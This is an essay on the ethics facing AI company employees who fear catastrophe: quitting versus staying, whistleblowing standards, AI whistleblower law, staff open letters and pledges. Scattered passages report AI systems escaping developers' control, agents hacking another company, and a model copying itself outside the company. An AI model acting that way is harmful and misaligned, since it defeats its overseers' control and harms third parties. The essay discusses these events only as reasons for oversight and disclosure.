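The *replacement argument* is that quitting changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will do the job. A commenter on the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a plea for researchers to quit, gives a typical version. The commenter puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still advises concerned researchers to stay. The commenter argues that their replacements will probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, and that those who stay can press for a pause when the time comes.

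Whether quitting reduces risk depends on how able the replacement is. Suppose a researcher's technical work adds 10 units of risk, where a unit is some tiny share of the total, and their caution in meetings and reviews removes 2, for a net of 8. If the company replaces them with someone 95% as able who brings no caution, the net rises to 9.5, so quitting does harm. If the best available successor is only 70% as able and also brings no caution, the net falls to 7, so quitting helps. With these numbers, quitting helps only if the successor is less than 80% as able.

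AI companies pay their best researchers enormous sums, which suggests that the next candidate isn't nearly as good. And if a company replaces a researcher who quits by hiring from a rival, the industry is still one researcher short until somebody new enters it. But a junior engineer whose job has hundreds of qualified applicants is probably replaceable, and quitting quietly would achieve very little.

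Bernard Williams wrote the best-known philosophical case about replacement in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams objects that George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what the other man would do. He also argues that George would hardly have commitments at all if he had to abandon even his deepest ones whenever other people's plans made that useful.

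Many people would respect George for refusing, even if the weapons arrive sooner as a result. But his case fits AI researchers imperfectly, because he finds the work itself repugnant, while most of them enjoy theirs and fear what it may lead to. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on the dangers of AI for almost a decade. If preventing catastrophe is Hubinger's deepest commitment, integrity might require him to stay. A clear conscience can also justify only so much harm to others. If George's refusal brought forward a nerve agent that killed thousands, their families could fairly ask why his principles were worth those deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, integrity is a weak reason to quit if quitting would make catastrophe more likely.

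Derek Parfit offers a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that an act which makes no difference can still be wrong, because it may be one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, they have murdered him even though each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. AI staff may be in a similar position, since together they could do what none of them can do alone. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) writes that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

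But neither gunman makes anything worse by not shooting, whereas a careful researcher who quits alone may leave the work to someone reckless. Carlsmith adds that some developers apparently intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so a person who acts as they would want everyone to act won't change what those developers do. Parfit's argument is a good answer to someone who says that leaving would make no difference, but a poor one to someone who has grounds for thinking that leaving would do harm.

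Another of Parfit's examples should trouble people who stay to work on safety. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to lift them out. Three are ready. A man who joins them could claim a quarter of the credit for saving a hundred lives. But a fifth volunteer is standing by, and the man could save ten other people on his own elsewhere. He should go, because then 110 people live instead of 100. A safety researcher whose employer has a queue of good applicants is in the same position. They can count only the difference between what they do and what the next candidate would do as a reason to stay, not everything their team achieves. Anyone who excuses work on capabilities by saying that someone else would do it anyway has to accept the same argument here.

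A person should also refuse some acts even when someone else is sure to do them. A soldier who shoots a prisoner can't excuse himself by saying that the next man in the squad would have obeyed. Most work at an AI company is much less directly connected to any death. But suppose an engineer believed that tonight's training run had a 30% chance of killing everyone, and started it because a colleague would otherwise do so. That act would be much closer to the soldier's. Assigning a high probability to disaster gives a person far stronger reason to refuse when the risk comes from one act, like starting this run, than when it comes from ten years of work by thousands of people.

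### Influence from inside and outside

In his letter of 8 October urging safety-minded researchers to leave, Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also thinks nobody is prepared to build self-improving AI safely, and he rejects both the claim that the United States must reach it before China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally.

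This is a fair reply to people who stay because they want their side to win. It doesn't answer someone who stays to make one company less dangerous, since safety work that fails to slow a race can still catch a model that is about to do something terrible. Bengio is more persuasive about what people could do instead. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He says it lacks time and people. He is recruiting, but a researcher who joins LawZero adds to safety work as well as withdrawing their labour from the race.

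Carlsmith had addressed much of this eleven months earlier. He wants the world to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. But he thinks somebody must also learn how to make frontier models safe, since most proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that work. A company can also help bring a pause about, he says, in ways such as sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. He concedes that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's safety talent, and he is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing good things that would cripple its business.

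An insider can also lose their influence suddenly. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three members of its safety and alignment staff, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. This is one side of a dispute, but two of them had worked on the investigation into OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people stay at AI companies to do that kind of work. Their time at OpenAI also shows what insiders can achieve. Wang coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it.

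Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August because he expected to have more influence elsewhere. He thinks holding AI progress to today's pace could be a win, but he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. So he decided to join METR, an outside evaluator. Benton describes his former colleagues as caught between quitting, which lets less conscientious people replace them, and staying, which risks making them complicit in an enormous harm. His own reason for leaving would hold even if staying involved no complicity. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit by early October. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

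### Similar worries, opposite choices

Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in the same week that Coxon left an AI company. Goedecke describes him as having joined OpenAI, but he did not join its staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". In a footnote, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

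By mid-November he was saying that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. He was still on the board, but Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

| Person | Stated risk | Choice | Position on the argument for quitting |
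|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Double digits, for the loss of humanity's future | Joined Anthropic, November 2025 | Doubts that Anthropic does net harm; thinks good work there can be right even if it does |
| Hubinger | Over 10%, for extinction within ten years | Stayed at Anthropic | Seems to think that his influence outweighs any complicity |
| Christiano | 15%, for irreversible loss of control within three years | Joined OpenAI's board, September 2026 | Oversees the work without building the models; hopes to reduce the risk |
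| Coxon | No figure; AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Left the industry, September 2026 | Appears to accept all four premises |
| Benton | No figure; humanity "may not survive" | Left Anthropic for METR, August 2026 | Sees no benefit from staying that outweighs the case for outside checks |
| Zarkesh | No figure | Left Anthropic, August 2026 | Came to doubt that the company makes the world safer |

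Nothing here suggests that the people who left have the highest credences, though on the simple view they should. None of the three published a number, while everyone in the table who stayed or joined gave a figure of about 10% or more. The forum commenter who recommends staying has a higher credence than any of them has stated.

They disagree more about what employees can justify by pointing to the race. Coxon thinks private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such powerful AI, as The Next Web reports. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible, an attitude he calls "almost resignation". Hubinger would presumably call it realism, though he has offered little public argument for staying beyond his belief that Anthropic is trying its best.

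### Rotblat and the bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining it no longer held, though he was no more worried than before about what an atomic bomb could do. He had gone to Los Alamos from Liverpool in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb and thought that only an Allied one could deter him from using it. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb effort. He asked to leave, agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

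Rotblat changed his mind because a German bomb had come to seem unlikely. The chance that the American bomb would kill a great many people was high when he arrived and no lower when he left. He had accepted that danger to deter Hitler, and he could no longer justify the work once there was nothing left to deter.

Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb project, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than eight months later. But the scientists who stayed didn't have much influence either. In July 1945, 70 of them in Chicago signed a petition urging restraint, and it never reached President Truman. According to Rotblat, his colleagues most often said they carried on out of scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

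Many AI employees have a purpose like Rotblat's. They want to keep a worse company, or China, from building powerful AI first. His example suggests deciding in advance what news would show that this purpose no longer applies. One possible example came in November, when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which companies usually guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch to competitors, though he notes that OpenAI may also expect to gain from an agreement to pace development by that measure. If an employee can't think of anything a rival could do that would lead them to leave, they probably have some other reason for staying.

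### What a higher credence changes

If nothing else changes, higher confidence that AI could kill many people strengthens the case for leaving or staying, whichever was already better for the world. But the salary, friends and interesting problems are worth no more than before. Someone whose job does a little harm might reasonably keep it at 1% confidence because a sick parent depends on the money, but that choice is much harder to defend at 20%. A person should therefore be willing to sacrifice more as their confidence rises. Whether that means leaving or staying in a job they have come to hate depends on what they can do in each place.

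An employee who makes models more capable should usually leave that work, because it contributes directly to the danger. The fact that someone else would take the job justifies staying only if the successor would be nearly as able and clearly less careful, which few people can show. The employee can often use the same skills in safety research or at an outside evaluator.

The decision is less clear-cut for safety researchers, and it should depend more on what they have achieved at the company than on how likely they think catastrophe is. A researcher who has got a dangerous release delayed has a good reason to stay if they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and a better one if they put it at 30%. A researcher who has lost every argument for two years should seriously consider jobs elsewhere, and should do so sooner the more likely they think catastrophe is. Christiano is less involved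 in building the models than either of these researchers and has more power over how OpenAI manages the risk, so even a much higher estimate wouldn't by itself give him a reason to resign. He would have a reason if the company stopped acting on its safety committee's advice.

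## Objecting, warning and disclosing

Employees can speak up about the danger whether they stay or leave. How much evidence they need depends on whom they tell and whether they reveal anything secret.

Employees need the least confidence to object internally. If an engineer wrongly suspects that a safety test is flawed, a few colleagues lose an hour. An employee who states their own estimate in public, as Hubinger did, needs honesty more than proof. They should say that the number is a judgement, because many listeners will take it for a measurement.

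Giving confidential facts to an authority breaks a promise to the employer and may harm colleagues, so the employee needs specific facts and good reason to think they are true. Unlike a newspaper, a regulator can demand more documents. It can also keep them secret, while rivals and hackers can read what a newspaper publishes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), going to the media raises more ethical questions than reporting internally or to an authority.

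Employees need the same evidence for an accusation however likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely needs just as much evidence that a manager faked a test result as someone who thinks it is 2% likely.

### De George and Davis

*Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It can damage an innocent company, and whistleblowers often make huge personal sacrifices, as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* points out. The business ethicist Richard De George tried to take account of both problems. On his view, an employee may go public if:

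1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. the employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and explained their moral concern; and
3. the superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has then tried every other internal channel, up to the board if necessary.

The employee has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

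4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
5. they have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

Summaries sometimes merge De George's two lists of conditions. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle*, for example, presents all five conditions as necessary for permission, which would rule out many disclosures that De George allows.

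The fourth condition is about the quality of the employee's evidence, and the fifth is roughly about their marginal effect. Greater confidence that catastrophe is coming does not alone make either condition easier to meet.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues that accounts like De George's fit real whistleblowers badly in three ways. Those accounts treat whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many reveal wrongs, such as fraud or lying, that threaten nobody's safety. Whistleblowers also usually fail to prevent the harm they report.

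Davis instead proposes that the duty comes from complicity. An employee must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work, they belong to the organisation voluntarily, and they believe that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak out. These beliefs must be both justified and true. Davis doesn't require the employee to have documents or any prospect of success.

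His theory explains why an accountant might feel obliged to expose a fraud that is already over. It explains less well why governments protect whistleblowers, whose disclosures often do considerable damage to the companies they expose. Legislators presumably care more about preventing harm than about keeping employees' consciences clear.

### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and on earlier flights hot gas had leaked past some of them. In July 1985 he warned the company's vice-president of engineering in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the Challenger launch, he and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the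 coldest previous flight.

NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the vice-president to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the disaster that people had asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't. He had said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". The data were mixed, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were much closer.

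Under De George's conditions, Boisjoly was probably permitted to call a reporter that night, because he had warned his superiors repeatedly and there was no time to reach the board. But he had no duty to call, because his data hadn't convinced NASA and a call to a newspaper was unlikely to stop a launch the next morning.

Davis's theory is stricter. Boisjoly's work had helped to build the boosters, so if approving the launch was a serious wrong, he arguably had to reveal what he knew even if nobody would listen. That seems a lot to ask of someone who had just spent hours arguing against the launch.

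After the disaster, Boisjoly gave the commission internal memos and testified against his managers' account. His career at the company never recovered. Davis uses the testimony as a test case because it came too late to save the crew. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, he would have helped his employer mislead the inquiry. A defender of De George can reply that an honest account of the failure protected later crews, who flew on redesigned boosters. Both theories can explain the testimony, but his silence the night before is easy to excuse only under De George's.

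### A danger that nobody can document

Boisjoly could photograph the sooty seals that worried him. Suppose a researcher who trains models puts the chance of catastrophe within five years at 30%, because for three years she has watched the models improve faster than anyone's understanding of them. She has no photograph or memo that would show others what she has seen.

De George's first condition is that the company *will* do serious harm. He can hardly have meant that the harm must be certain, so suppose a 30% risk is enough. An employee who puts the risk at 30% reports her concern to her manager, who may well agree, since some companies' leaders have said similar things in public. She is then permitted to go public, but she has no duty to, because she has no evidence that would convince an impartial observer. The same would be true if she put the risk at 90%.

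It would be strange if someone who was 90% sure that everyone was about to die had no duty to tell anybody. De George's account is more plausible if it applies only to making accusations and disclosing confidential documents. A person who says "I think this is 90% likely, and here is why" is reporting their own belief, and they don't need documents to do that.

On Davis's theory, an employee's duty to disclose could arise at a much lower credence. If imposing a 2% risk of death on people without their consent is seriously wrong, and her work contributes to it, she doesn't need documents. But she can reveal only what people don't already know. The companies' leaders have said publicly that their technology might destroy the world, so repeating this won't end her complicity. To end it, she would have to stop doing the work. She could usefully disclose something narrower that the company had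 concealed, such as a skipped test or a model's escape.

The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 are the closest AI parallel to Boisjoly's sooty seals, because the systems had failed in a way that could be much more serious next time. An employee who knew the company was hiding a similar escape could meet De George's fourth condition without estimating the probability of extinction.

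### What the law asks for

Whistleblower laws base protection on what an employee reasonably believes, and they don't set a probability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the most relevant to the big American AI companies. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

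The California Legislature's *SB 53* bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from such a risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but does not list journalists.

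A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include many safety researchers but probably not Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers all employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the whistleblower every month and share reports with its directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in the report.

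In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Their reports can include reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur". The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, or if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as "a risk of irreversible damage".

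Extinction would be irreversible, but the information an employee discloses must still concern a breach. Concealing a dangerous test result might count, because the act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Building superintelligence isn't a breach in itself. An employee fired in San Francisco may also struggle to use European law at all.

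The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Senate version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to committee on 15 May 2025. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for AI Act breaches | US federal bill |
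|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Not law as of August 2026 |
| Who it protects | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A federal violation, or a danger the company failed to respond to appropriately |
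| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Disclosure to the press | No | In limited cases | No |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but they worry about its wording on a company's response. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company failed to respond appropriately. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The bill also doesn't clearly protect equity, which is often the most an AI company employee has to lose, and it leaves out evaluators at outside organisations. Benton might have had more protection under the bill if he had stayed at Anthropic instead of joining METR.

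All three standards separate how sure an employee is of the facts from how likely those facts are to lead to disaster. Suppose one employee is 95% sure that a model copied itself outside the company, and thinks there is a 2% chance that people will die as a result. Another thinks there is a 60% chance of extinction, based on general arguments about superintelligence. The first employee has a much stronger legal case.

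The size of the risk still matters under the federal bill, whose phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting government whistleblowers. In a 2010 case about the chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court applied that law by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A small chance of a huge disaster next month might qualify, while a larger chance of such a disaster ten years from now might look speculative.

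### Open letters and pressure from staff

The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sought promises from AI companies to fill a gap in ordinary whistleblower law. Its 13 signers couldn't rely on that law because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last request closely resembles De George's third condition.

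The July 2026 letter had far more signers. On launch day, 28 July, a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contained 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's own site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 at one point, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

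This mild wording helped the letter attract signers, because people could sign without endorsing a slowdown now or any particular view of the danger. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter went about as far as it could while still attracting so many important signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that it was "softpedaling". He noted that the letter describes a good future as "not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is closer to 2–20% or over 90%.

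Soares is right that a reader could finish the letter without learning that some of its signers think everyone might die. But a blunter letter with 50 signatures would have given governments less evidence of how widely employees at rival companies support preparing for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reproduces one count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though the staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research.

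By autumn, some researchers were pressing their employers more directly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

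These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, and the most sought-after have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But staff pressure isn't the only explanation for OpenAI's positions. The company says they follow from what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash. OpenAI's tolerance also had limits, and it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Employees who want to press a company from inside should be especially careful with its secrets, because a breach would give it a good reason to fire them and even an allegation could serve as a pretext.

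### Conditional pledges

Organising is hard when each person waits for someone else. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes spending months asking senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, and says nearly all declined. Resigning alone doesn't solve this because, as a commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* observes, employees who resign lose all their bargaining power with the company.

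*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each of the leading companies signed the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

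Suppose a walkout will stop a company's next training run only if 300 researchers join, and each of them would lose $100,000 in pay. All 300 would give up that much to stop the run, but nobody wants to lose the money for a walkout of 40. If each expects only 40 others to join, everyone keeps working, although they would all prefer to walk out together. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. The pledge can solve it because nobody loses pay until enough people have signed. Even a researcher who doubts that enough colleagues will sign can join, since a low chance of reaching the target reduces the expected loss of pay along with the expected benefit.

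It is hard to choose *N*, the number of signatures at which the pledge takes effect. If the pledge needs only 300 people to succeed and 500 have signed, the next researcher can keep working and still get the result they want. A higher *N* reduces this temptation but makes the pledge less likely to take effect.

The companies may be in a harder situation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them as unable to slow down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by continuing to race even if its rivals stopped, so each would want to break a conditional promise as soon as it took effect. Holding companies to their promises would therefore take monitoring and penalties, which is roughly what the July letter asked governments to start working on. Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law.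 *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that they can coordinate.

Researchers who refuse to work take personal risks. Workers in the United States on H-1B visas have about 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and researchers in China may face worse than dismissal. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it isn't clear that it would protect a refusal to build a dangerous product. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would also need their staff to take part. The person who proposed the pledge had no plans to run it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted it.

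Even without a pledge, learning what colleagues think can make it easier to act. The computer scientist John Schulman wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an earlier letter, from February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff made a similar point about the Pentagon's negotiations with their employers, writing that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

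### False alarms and silence

Suppose a warning does an amount of good *B* if the danger is real and an amount of harm *F* if it isn't. Warning is better than silence when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F*)

Suppose a warning would do ten times as much good if the danger is real as harm if it isn't. The threshold for warning is then a 1/11 probability that the danger is real, or about 9%. If the warning would do a hundred times as much good, the threshold is about 1%. So an employee doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely before warning about it. But the calculation should count only the good that this particular warning does, which could be very small if the public has heard it many times before.

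*F* can be large. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, and a few hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. In their history of the episode, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg report that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Those estimates, which are similar to the ones AI researchers give now, were never properly discussed when the government was deciding. An explicit estimate of 10% would have made it easier to suggest stockpiling the vaccine and waiting.

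A justified warning can also look wrong in hindsight. If NASA had listened to Boisjoly and launched on a warmer day, the flight might well have gone smoothly, and some managers would have remembered him as the engineer who delayed a launch needlessly. Someone who warns of ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, has a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen. People who warn about AI should therefore say in advance what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk, so that others can judge them by more than whether a catastrophe happens.

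Silence misleads people too. As *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out, the public may see that the people who know the technology best keep working on it and assume that the danger is small. An employee who privately believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill many people, and says nothing, adds to that impression.

Nobody can control how far a warning spreads. Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI had 6.1 million views, and a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference mainly to timing, since the public had by then turned against data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on *availability cascades*, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people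 keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

### Coxon's warning and Robinson's

Many journalists thought Coxon should have been more specific. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon identified no project to shut down, gave no example of managers ignoring a warning sign and suggested no new legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy.

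The complaint about legislation is a little unfair, since Coxon did call for a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though that is more of a goal than a plan. The complaint about evidence is stronger. *A justification of whistleblowing* argues that a disclosure should be informative, truthful and supported by evidence, and Coxon's post gave little detail or evidence. But his main claim was about what the people building AI believe, and several of his colleagues confirmed it under their own names within days. Forlini herself thinks his lack of detail may have made it easier for other researchers to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything first.

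David Robinson was much more specific when he left OpenAI. In his essay for *The Atlantic*, which Constantin summarises, he wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. His example was its failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted nuclear-style safeguards, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but other people do.

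The comparison with nuclear reactors is limited because a reactor's backup systems protect against pumps and valves that fail by accident, while a capable AI might look for a way past every safeguard. Nuclear engineers also know far more about how a reactor melts down than anyone knows about how a superintelligence would behave. Even so, a regulator could start work on Robinson's proposals now, and they would be worth adopting whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 50%. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Evaluators and remaining staff can check whether it is doing so.

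## How to avoid overreacting to an uncertain estimate

An employee can have good evidence, report it honestly and still do more harm than good because they misjudged the danger or the effects of their actions. An employee *overreacts* by doing something they would reject if they had a better estimate of the danger or knew more about the act's effects, and *underreacts* by failing to do something they would choose if they had that knowledge. Neither depends on luck, so someone who resigns over a 10% risk hasn't overreacted just because the catastrophe never happens.

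Underreacting is risky too. A researcher underreacts if she keeps quiet about a suspicious test result when an hour's checking would have convinced her to object. A person can also be right about the danger and still overreact, for example by leaking a secret to alarm the public when the leak mostly helps a reckless competitor.

### When one person is enough

Suppose 1,000 employees know a secret training method that makes models much more capable. Publishing it would show the public how fast AI is advancing, but it would also help every careless developer and do harm on balance. All 1,000 want what is best for everyone, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that they all judge correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that somebody publishes.

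This is the *unilateralist's curse*, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe. When many people can each take an act alone, whoever most overestimates its value tends to take it. If each of *N* people has a chance *e* of making the mistake, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one acts is

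1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ

With 100 people in the example it is under 10%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

Nobody in the example is selfish or biased. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to improve, but its highest estimate gets worse. If one person can act alone, only the highest estimate matters. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01, and a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

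The 63% figure assumes that employees make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption about people who read the same memos and talk to each other. If all 1,000 employees always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 0.1%. The real figure for any company would lie somewhere between the two.

The curse also matters much more for some acts, such as publishing the secret, than for others, such as resigning. One employee in 1,000 who resigns by mistake adds only one resignation, but one who publishes by mistake gives everyone the secret, even if the other 999 rightly kept it.

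Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from Rotblat's life. In 1939, five years before he went to Los Alamos, he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project, which overstates his role, since two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the memorandum that persuaded the government. Their memorandum still supports the point, because it shows that Rotblat's silence could not have kept the idea secret for long.

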